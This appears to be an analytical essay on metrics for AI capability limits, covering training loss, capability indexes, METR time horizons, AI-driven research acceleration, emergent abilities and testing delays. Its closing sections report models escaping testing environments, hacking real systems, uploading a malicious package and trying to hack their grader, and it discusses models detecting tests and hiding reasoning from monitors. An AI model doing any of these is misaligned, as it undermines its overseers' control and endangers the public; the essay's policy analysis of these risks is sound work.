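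Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, is that a developer could game the measure with almost no effort, making its model's loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, but the model could still be very good at everything else.

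A less obvious version would also work. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of only one in a thousand to one token in every hundred. If nothing else changes, the loss becomes

0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × ln 1000 ≈ 0.82

The model is now back above 0.8 and has kept almost all its abilities. An auditor who could examine the loss token by token would probably notice this trick but might miss a more careful one.

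Finally, Kaplan thinks a limit would push developers towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further concern from Anthropic, that developers waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train and might then advance quickly once they were allowed to cross it.

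The evidence about reinforcement learning seems strong enough to rule out loss as the only measure. It is a weaker objection to Pachocki's proposal, because he wanted limits based on several measurements. It is harder to judge whether a limit would make models less safe, since that depends on how developers would respond, and none has yet had to respond to one.

Loss may also be quite a good guide to how hard a model is to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, so a person or program that monitors the written reasoning would miss more of what the model is doing. This fits Pachocki's idea of tying each limit to progress in monitoring, even if loss is a poor guide to the danger from weapons.

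Loss is hard to compare between companies because developers split text into tokens in different ways and test on different text. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one company's method divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, the reported losses per token are 0.76 and 0.95. Kaplan therefore says that people can compare the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves but not their heights. Even OpenAI's curve may mix two methods, because GPT-4o split text differently from GPT-4.

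Ivanov's study suggests that developers could overcome much of this. It adjusted for the way each model splits text and measured loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection. The choice of text made little difference to the main result. This partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspected that the recent fall in OpenAI's loss might be an artefact of its test. OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase, and recent models have had more training on code. Anyone can run Ivanov's check on models with open weights, but for closed models an outside auditor would need access to each company's base models and a shared set of text that the companies had never seen.

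### Using loss to decide on a release

Pachocki's limit on training loss would stop a developer from training a model past a certain point. If a loss limit governed release instead, the model would already exist and the developer could test what it does. A loss below the limit would be a reason to test harder, or to withhold the model until the tests were finished, because a model that predicts text so well is unlikely to be weak. A higher loss would not justify skipping the tests, since later training can add so much capability.

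Loss is more useful when a developer plans to publish weights. Suppose a company had published the weights of a model with GPT-4o's loss in 2024. Its own tests would have put the model near 127 on Anthropic's index, but another team with enough compute could have applied reinforcement learning to the weights and might have gained many of the 22 points that separate GPT-4o from o3. The base model's loss gives a warning about what others might build from it that the finished model's score doesn't. A developer could sensibly set limits on both the loss and the score.

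Under a limit on release, someone could still steal an unreleased model, or the company could use it internally to build a stronger one. A limit on training would prevent both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a partial remedy in which developers would wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it in their own AI research. But a release limit is easier to adopt because a company that withholds one model can still train the next, so it doesn't need its rivals to agree first.

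The proposal also involved publishing OpenAI's loss figures. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands, but he decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publication.

### General capability indexes

A capability index measures the finished model, so it includes what reinforcement learning adds. The best-known public one, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into a single score, much as Ho and colleagues did. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the method can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Harder benchmarks can therefore replace saturated ones without restarting the index.

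A capability index score comes from a finished model, so it is available later than training loss. A developer can still get some warning from the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier score rises by about 16.6 points a year. At that rate, a company that believed danger began 10 points above its current model could expect to reach that level in about seven months.

It is harder to know how many points above the current model's score the danger begins. An index combines performance across subjects, so two models with the same score could differ a lot in biology. An ability may also appear suddenly without showing up in the index, since the other tests can keep the overall trend smooth. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to connect general scores to more specific abilities. Some of their methods first predicted a general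 measure of ability from inputs such as compute or release date, then used it to predict a model's scores on tests of acting as an autonomous agent. They checked their methods by forecasting results they already knew. A developer could do the same for a dangerous ability if it had enough past results on that ability to fit the second step, but it probably won't have enough for the newest dangers.

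A capability index is more useful than training loss for comparing developers, because Epoch AI can run the same public tests on every developer's released models. Companies also have their own indexes. Anthropic's covers around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't place its scores on the public scale. An unreleased model has no public score unless its developer lets someone test it.

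Most companies want high scores, which gives some protection against a developer hiding what its model can do. That would change if a company had to withhold a model that scored high. It could then train less on the kinds of task in the index, or put less effort into elicitation. The opposite error already happens when developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks and get scores that overstate how useful the models are in practice.

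A change in the rate of progress also takes months to show up in an index. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the rate doubled from 16.6 points a year, the frontier would be about 4 points above the old trend after three months, which is within an interval of that width. After six months it would be about 8 points above, and the change would probably be visible.

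*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic, when it tested Mythos Preview, fitted one line to the scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. The ratio depends on the breakpoint, and because so few models come after any of the breakpoints, one unusually strong model can change the result.

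### The length of task a model can complete

METR uses a measure with a more natural unit, which is human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave models tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long skilled people took to do the same ones. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A simple form of the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

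where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success and *b* is how steeply that chance falls. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, read off the same curve and always much shorter. If *b* is 1 and the 50 per cent horizon is eight hours, the 80 per cent horizon is two hours. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should use the 80 per cent horizon. The 50 per cent horizon is more relevant for a trigger, but even that may be too strict for hacking, because an attacker can often retry. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 75 per cent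 of the time.

Human working time is easier to compare and harder to game than training loss, because it means the same thing at every company and METR is independent of the developers it tests. It also tracks some dangers fairly directly, since long network attacks and long AI research projects both require a model to keep working and correct its mistakes over many hours. It is a much weaker guide to whether a model can coach someone through a biology experiment.

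If the time horizons of successive models keep growing at a steady rate, a developer has some warning before they reach a threshold. A horizon that doubles every seven months will quadruple in 14. But Epoch AI found that growth in the horizons METR measures sped up by about 40 per cent in October 2024, and a speed-up of that size would cut the 14 months to 10.

The horizon is also becoming harder to measure as it grows. METR needs tasks that take people longer than the horizon, and it has to know how long they take. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. If a model completed half of 31 equally long tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 68 per cent. METR now says that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". A developer could lose this indicator just as models become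 able to work for days at a time.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI helps people build better AI, the other indicators all give less warning because capabilities rise faster. At 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer that needs four months to respond must leave a safety margin of about 5.5 points below the dangerous level. If the rate of progress doubles, the margin must be about 11 points. How much AI speeds up AI research is therefore worth tracking, even though it doesn't directly show whether a particular model is dangerous.

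The most detailed public estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

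Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

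METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. This estimate is the least certain part of the assessment, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A change in training methods could produce a similar break in the trend. According to Epoch AI, growth on its public index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Human researchers were presumably doing most of the work then. Epoch AI also found no speed-up on one of the four measures it examined, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under that benchmark's tight limits.

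This explanation fits 2024 better than 2026. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of the gain from the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning could explain the latest break only if developers made another large advance in it in late 2025. That is possible, and METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration at that time. But OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since February 2026, and reinforcement learning can't explain that because it comes after pretraining. The loss data come from a different company, however, and larger training runs or new ideas from people could also have lowered the loss.

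The cause of an acceleration affects what is likely to happen next. A new training method might give a burst of progress that fades, but if AI is doing the research, each better model could speed up work on the next one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes progress partly to more compute and partly to better methods. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need compute. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight,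 tripling the rate of improvement through labour alone requires nine times as much labour. Cotra also allows for new ideas getting harder to find, and puts the required increase at perhaps tenfold. That is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

The agreement is interesting, but self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question employees answered in a survey about Mythos and how long they spent on it. People may report how much faster they write code, although the company wants to know how much sooner a better model will be ready.

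Anthropic has since proposed some more direct measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute between uses. The share of work is easier to record than the speed-up, but it can be misleading. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the tasks and the remaining tenth still takes people as long as before, progress may hardly speed up. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as research before anyone could compare them.

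### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already uses acceleration as a threshold. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July 2026, a model or group of models crosses the threshold when two conditions hold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute, must also be a plausible cause.

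Anthropic came very close to this threshold before it said that it had crossed it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning.

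No measurement now available can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later interval for growth on the index, from 1.5 to 2.8, is more than forty times as wide as the difference between them. A company that waits for clear evidence that the rate has doubled may still be waiting months after the doubling. It would be better for the company to treat the line as crossed once it can no longer rule that out, as Anthropic did with the biological risks from Claude Opus 4.

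In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

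Because the policy uses the word "expect", a forecast can trigger it before the acceleration has fully happened, which is an advantage over most capability thresholds. The drawback is that Anthropic makes the forecast itself. It could reasonably have made the same prediction in August, and the wording doesn't specify how confident the company has to be or how far ahead it should look. OpenAI's 2018 Charter was more exact, referring to a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If Anthropic also stated a probability and a period, and published its forecasts as it made them, outsiders could at least check whether it had followed its own rule.

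## Whether dangerous capabilities appear without warning

Anthropic could forecast its overall rate of progress because it had a trend to extend. It is harder to forecast a particular ability, such as breaking into a company's network, which may jump while the overall trend stays smooth. If dangerous abilities jump like this, a trigger might give no warning at all. People who worry about this often run together three claims:

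- the ability rises steeply as models grow;
- nobody predicted the rise;
- nobody could have predicted it.

A sudden event can still be easy to predict. A total solar eclipse darkens the sky within minutes, but astronomers know the date years ahead. A developer that can foresee a steep rise in a capability can set its trigger early enough to allow for it. If nobody foresaw the rise, perhaps nobody measured the right thing, and a better measurement could help next time. Every early trigger fails only when nobody could have predicted the capability. The developer then has to find the capability in the finished model before release, and will do so only if somebody thinks to test for it.

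### The jumps that researchers reported in 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how loss falls so regularly as developers add compute, data and parameters that they can calculate in advance the resources needed to reach a given loss. However, they cannot tell which specific abilities the model will have at that loss. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day. One task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves.

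They gave three examples:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (OpenAI's GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Exam questions with four options (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

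These abilities are harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful ones might appear in the same way. Their evidence that abilities appear suddenly is weaker than it seems, because the two Gopher results come from models more than 45-fold apart in size, and the score may have risen gradually between them.

Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It called an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extending the scores of smaller models. That leaves open whether some measurement other than those scores would have predicted them.

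Experts can easily misread why a model fails a test. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times as much compute, and PaLM beat chance. A developer whose models keep failing a hacking test could likewise conclude that the models lack something basic when they are only too small.

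Wei and colleagues also found that the scale at which an ability appears varies between model families. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at about 2 × 10²² operations in GPT-3 but at 10²³ in Google's LaMDA. Some ways of using a model also work only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only above roughly 10²³ operations, so testers who tried it on smaller models might have dismissed it.

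### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets most of the digits right scores the same as one that gets none right.

Their argument begins with the smooth fall in loss. If a model's loss on each token of an answer is *L*, its chance of getting that token right is

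*p* = *e*^(−*L*)

and its chance of getting all *n* tokens right, if the errors are independent, is *pⁿ*. As the loss falls, *p* rises gradually. But when *n* is large, *pⁿ* stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs fast.

The same thing happens with any task made of steps that must all succeed. For a task of 20 steps:

| Reliability of each step | Average number of steps done correctly | Chance that all 20 succeed |
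|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | about 1% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

If a model's reliability on each step of a 20-step task rises from 80 to 95 per cent, it gets three more steps right on average, but its chance of finishing the whole task rises about thirtyfold. A small test can make the change look even more abrupt. At 80 per cent reliability, a model that attempts the task 50 times has a 56 per cent chance of failing every time, in which case the testers would record a score of zero.

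Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger when whole answers were marked right or wrong, but it improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many digits were wrong. They also found that, with enough test questions, even the smallest models beat chance when only fully correct answers counted.

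Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed jumps came. Over 92 per cent of those jumps appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing. BIG-Bench has tens of thousands of combinations of task, score and model family, so some would probably look like jumps by chance. The researchers also created a jump on purpose, using networks that reproduce images and whose errors shrink smoothly as the networks grow. When they counted an image as a success only if its error was below a cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

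Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent errors is false, although the formula still matched the general shape of the GPT-3 results. They also wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

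### What a smooth score is worth as a warning

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a dangerous ability, a developer can predict it by scoring each step of the task separately. Suppose the danger begins when a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing all 20 steps, which requires about 89 per cent reliability on each, and that the error rate per step halves every six months. A developer whose model is now at 80 per cent per step has a little over five months before its model reaches that point. If it needs four months to test, decide and act, it has just enough time if it starts at once. A developer that measured only whole-task success would see a score of about 1 per cent and might well wait.

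Real harm may be all-or-nothing, since someone who completes only 19 of the 20 steps towards a working virus has no working virus. In Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4, every plan contained at least one critical failure, however well it scored. A developer therefore needs both a score that gives credit for partial progress, which better shows how close a model is to being dangerous, and a score that counts only complete success, which better reflects the danger itself.

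The average over steps can also hide a single step that the model usually fails. Suppose a model is 99 per cent reliable on 19 steps of a task and 5 per cent reliable on the last. Its average is 94 per cent, which would imply a 31 per cent chance of finishing if all the steps were equally hard. The actual chance is 4 per cent. If the next model is 99 per cent reliable on the last step too, the average rises by less than five points, but the chance of finishing rises to 82 per cent. Smooth scores therefore give good warning only if the developer knows what the steps are and tests each one separately. That is easier for a familiar kind of cyberattack than for a method of causing harm that nobody has thought of.

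If an attacker can see that a step has failed and try it once more, the chance of completing that step rises from 80 per cent to 96 per cent, and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 1 per cent to 44 per cent. With three tries per step, the chance of finishing is 85 per cent. In hacking, an attacker can often tell at once whether something worked, so a model could be dangerous well before it can complete an attack in one go. Retries help less in a laboratory, because each attempt takes time and materials and a mistake may go unnoticed for days.

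### Jumps that remain under a smoother score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps in performance that better scoring methods did not remove. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

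Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions using the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, and the turning point remained. They also tried the Brier score, a measure of error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for part of their case. It improved before the turning point, but this didn't show that the models knew any answers. A model that knows nothing about a question gets a Brier score of 0.75 if it spreads its probability evenly over four options, so a model that starts out confidently wrong can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence somewhat, although they used the Brier score on different tasks.

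*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides a cleaner counterexample, an artificial retrieval task that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. The jump comes from what the network can compute, regardless of how it is scored. Anyone who understands the task can predict the jump by working out how many layers are needed, but nobody can do that calculation for a real cyberattack.

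So steep rises do seem to happen, though less often than the 2022 lists suggested. This doesn't show whether a developer could have predicted them.

### How far ahead researchers have seen

Du and colleagues found their turning point after models had already shown the ability. Someone who knows that an ability appeared at a loss of 2.2 can predict when another model trained on the same text will gain it. This could help a company behind the leader if the two companies' losses were comparable, but Du and colleagues warn that losses from models trained on different text are not. No turning point is known for an ability that no model has yet shown.

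Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast abilities before they appeared. They found that a weak model fine-tuned on examples of a task began to succeed at a higher loss than it otherwise would, and that using more examples made the ability appear earlier. Fine-tuning a weak model therefore gives an early look at what a stronger model will be able to do without fine-tuning.

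They described a model's score on a task as

*score* = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, *A* is how fast the score improves, and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. They fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples, *D*, and found that *E* followed the curve

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *C*

where *k*, *a* and *C* are constants that they fitted to the results. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The value of *E* at that point is the forecast of when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

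To check the method, Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using only partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter open model, which performed at or very near chance. They compared the forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and all four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the stronger versions from the data to see how early the method would still have worked.

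The table gives their results as a lead in training compute, and the last two columns convert that lead into time. One uses the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, and the other assumes that a developer also triples its raw compute every year.

| Test | Lead in compute | Warning at sixfold growth a year | Warning at eighteenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times | 10 months | 6 months |
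| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times | 9 months | 6 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times | 4 months | 3 months |

A developer that needs four months to respond would have had enough warning on all four tests at the slower rate, though only just enough on the last. At the faster rate, it would have been late on two of them. The forecast also has to extend to the compute used for the next model. If a company's next training run uses ten times the compute of its last, a forecast that extends to only four times may miss capabilities that appear near the end of the run. The company could repeat the forecast partway through, since the method works on partly trained models.

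Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a set of hard programming problems, of which the three open Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16 per cent. They predicted that the ability to solve such problems would appear in a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast; the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a few simple tests that larger models had already passed. The method needs examples of the task, often several hundred, so a developer must first identify the ability to test for. For biological weapons, the developer would have to train the model on hazardous material or on harmless substitutes that may not behave the same way. Snell and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which must combine many skills. The forecasts cover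 only abilities gained in pretraining, not those a developer adds afterwards.

Developers can forecast an ability much further ahead once a model has begun to show it. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's success in predicting performance across a thousandfold difference in compute on a task where smaller models already did better than chance. At the growth rates in the table, a thousandfold increase would take between two and four years. Developers therefore have good reason to run very large tests and take the first small successes seriously, since even a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts may give them a curve they can extend.

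Testers can also miss a behaviour because it is rare. If 1,000 requests produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million requests. Jones and colleagues (2025) worked on predicting rare behaviours from small samples. A developer can use this kind of forecast to spot a problem before opening a model to millions of people, but the forecast does not cover the next model.

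### Luck in the training run

Two models trained in the same way can still turn out differently if training starts from different random numbers, which are set by a value called the seed. Ganguli and colleagues cite work on Atari games in which reinforcement learning gave very different results when only the seed changed. If language models vary in the same way, one model might learn a task that another with the same training does not.

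Variation between models of the same size could make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that 10 per cent of small models learn a task, 50 per cent of medium ones and 90 per cent of large ones. A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see the small one fail and the large one succeed, and may report that the ability appeared suddenly. A researcher who trains a hundred of each will see the share that learn the task rise steadily.

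A developer could use this to get a warning by training 20 small models. It would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing the ability in at least one, even though any single run would probably miss it. It can't do the same at the frontier, where one run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it might know only that its next model has a 50 per cent chance of acquiring the ability. Of the cases here, this is perhaps the closest to an ability that nobody could have predicted. But a trigger can be based on probabilities. A developer could restrict any model with more than, say, a 10 per cent chance of having the ability until tests show that the model lacks it.

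Hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training of a frontier model, so it is hard to tell how much luck matters. If the Atari results also apply to frontier models, luck may matter more as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

### What the loss figures of 2026 did not predict

OpenAI's loss figures provide a test on much more capable models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that Pachocki considers loss a reliable gauge of ability, even though benchmarks have gone out of date within months. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

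Yudkowsky is probably right, but although the lack of forecasts shows that the abilities were unpredicted, it is weak evidence that nobody could have predicted them. OpenAI did not publish the figures until November 2026, so outsiders could not have made forecasts in terms of them. Some of its own staff could have, but they may never have tried or never published the result.

Pachocki's own uncertainty is better evidence. He had the figures, yet he writes of the abilities he expects at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models at that level to be better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make a new ability easier to miss.

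A forecast from loss alone could hardly have produced the right list of abilities. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5 have similar losses, so such a forecast would have given both models the same abilities. OpenAI also measures loss on its own source code, so a low loss presumably indicates skill in programming and hacking more reliably than skill in biology.

Existing forecasting methods may also be too coarse. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. On OpenAI's scale, 0.1 is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and more than the fall from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects the next abilities. The comparison is rough because the two scales use different text, but a forecast with that margin of error could easily place an ability in the wrong generation of models.

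Forecasts by date did somewhat better, at least for hacking. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a time horizon of 50 minutes, doubling every seven months. Extending that trend puts ten-hour tasks in about April 2027. Claude Mythos Preview had completed its simulated ten-hour network attack by April 2026, about a year earlier than the trend predicted. With a doubling time of five months, close to the faster growth Epoch AI later found, the forecast would have been about five months late.

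This is a crude check, because completing one attack is a lower standard than succeeding half the time across many tasks. Still, anyone who followed the trend in 2025 would have expected long cyberattacks to become possible and been wrong mainly about the date. A developer that set its trigger a year early to allow for such an error would have been roughly on time.

OpenAI could run a fairer test on its next models. Before one reaches a loss of 0.70, the company could fine-tune weaker models on the abilities that worry it most, forecast a probability for each, and give the list to an outside evaluator such as METR. Developers would have grounds to base triggers on such forecasts if they proved accurate, and to leave a wider safety margin if they did not. The test would not cover abilities that nobody had thought to list.

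## The delay between training a model and deciding about it

A forecast that is off by a few months matters because developers take much longer than a few days to react. A dangerous ability appears at some point during training, and nobody notices it until the next scheduled test. The developer then has to run the test, interpret the results, decide what to do and build any safeguards it needs. Meanwhile, its staff may already be using the model, and the company is probably working on a better one.

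### How long each step takes

The time between tests depends on the developer's schedule. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model for dangerous abilities every time its effective compute rose fourfold, even during training. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning or better tools.

Tests in the middle of a training run can underestimate what a model will be able to do. An unfinished model has not had the later training that helps it use what it knows, so it may fail at tasks the finished model can do. Anthropic planned to fine-tune unfinished models before testing them, which reduces the problem but takes time.

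A year later the company reviewed its compliance with the policy. The review, posted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), reports that the latest tests finished three days late because teams were still improving their elicitation. Even so, some tests left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic responded by lengthening the testing interval from three months to six so testers would not have to rush. This was reasonable because a rushed test can miss an ability, but it also meant that an ability gained through fine-tuning or better tools could go unnoticed for twice as long.

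Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required thorough testing every six months or whenever effective compute rose fourfold. It said the company should ideally finish testing and make its decision within about a month. It gave no standard time for building safeguards, because that depends on what the safeguards are. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as switching customers to a weaker model for dangerous subjects.

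An ability that appears just after a test could go undetected for six months. If the safeguards take a month, Anthropic would need two more months to respond, for a total delay of eight months. If abilities appear at random times between tests, the average delay is five months.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July puts more weight on published reports. The company issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks because it might act against the company's wishes or can automate research.

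For some of these reports, Anthropic must also get an outside review. It sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and asks for their public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report, so the review may arrive after the decision it is about. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

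### Harm before release

A developer can avoid exposing the public to an untested model by finishing its tests before release, however long they take. But waiting doesn't prevent harm from what the model does inside the company or from theft of its weights. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore treated the risks of deploying a model separately from "containment risks", which arise from possessing one.

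By the summer of 2026, such risks had led to real incidents. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to achieve an objective. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

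The most serious case was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that one could take over many of the internet's computers within six to twelve months. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed six months between tests, which is as long as the lower end of that range.

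A developer therefore can't treat the testing period as safe. Testing for an ability also gives the model a chance to use that ability, so the developer needs strong isolation and monitoring before it knows whether the model requires them. It also needs a capability threshold for internal use, which a model should reach before the threshold for release.

Existing policies cover internal use unevenly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misuse before a model that reaches a dangerous level of skill in cyberattacks is offered to outsiders, but not before Google develops it further. For a model that reaches a dangerous level of skill in AI research, it also requires safeguards before large-scale internal use. This makes sense if the threat in cybersecurity is an outsider who misuses the model. It fits the 2026 incidents less well, because the models did the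 hacking while the companies that built them were using them. The framework covers models that might undermine human control only as an exploratory category, with no criteria for how much of that risk is acceptable.

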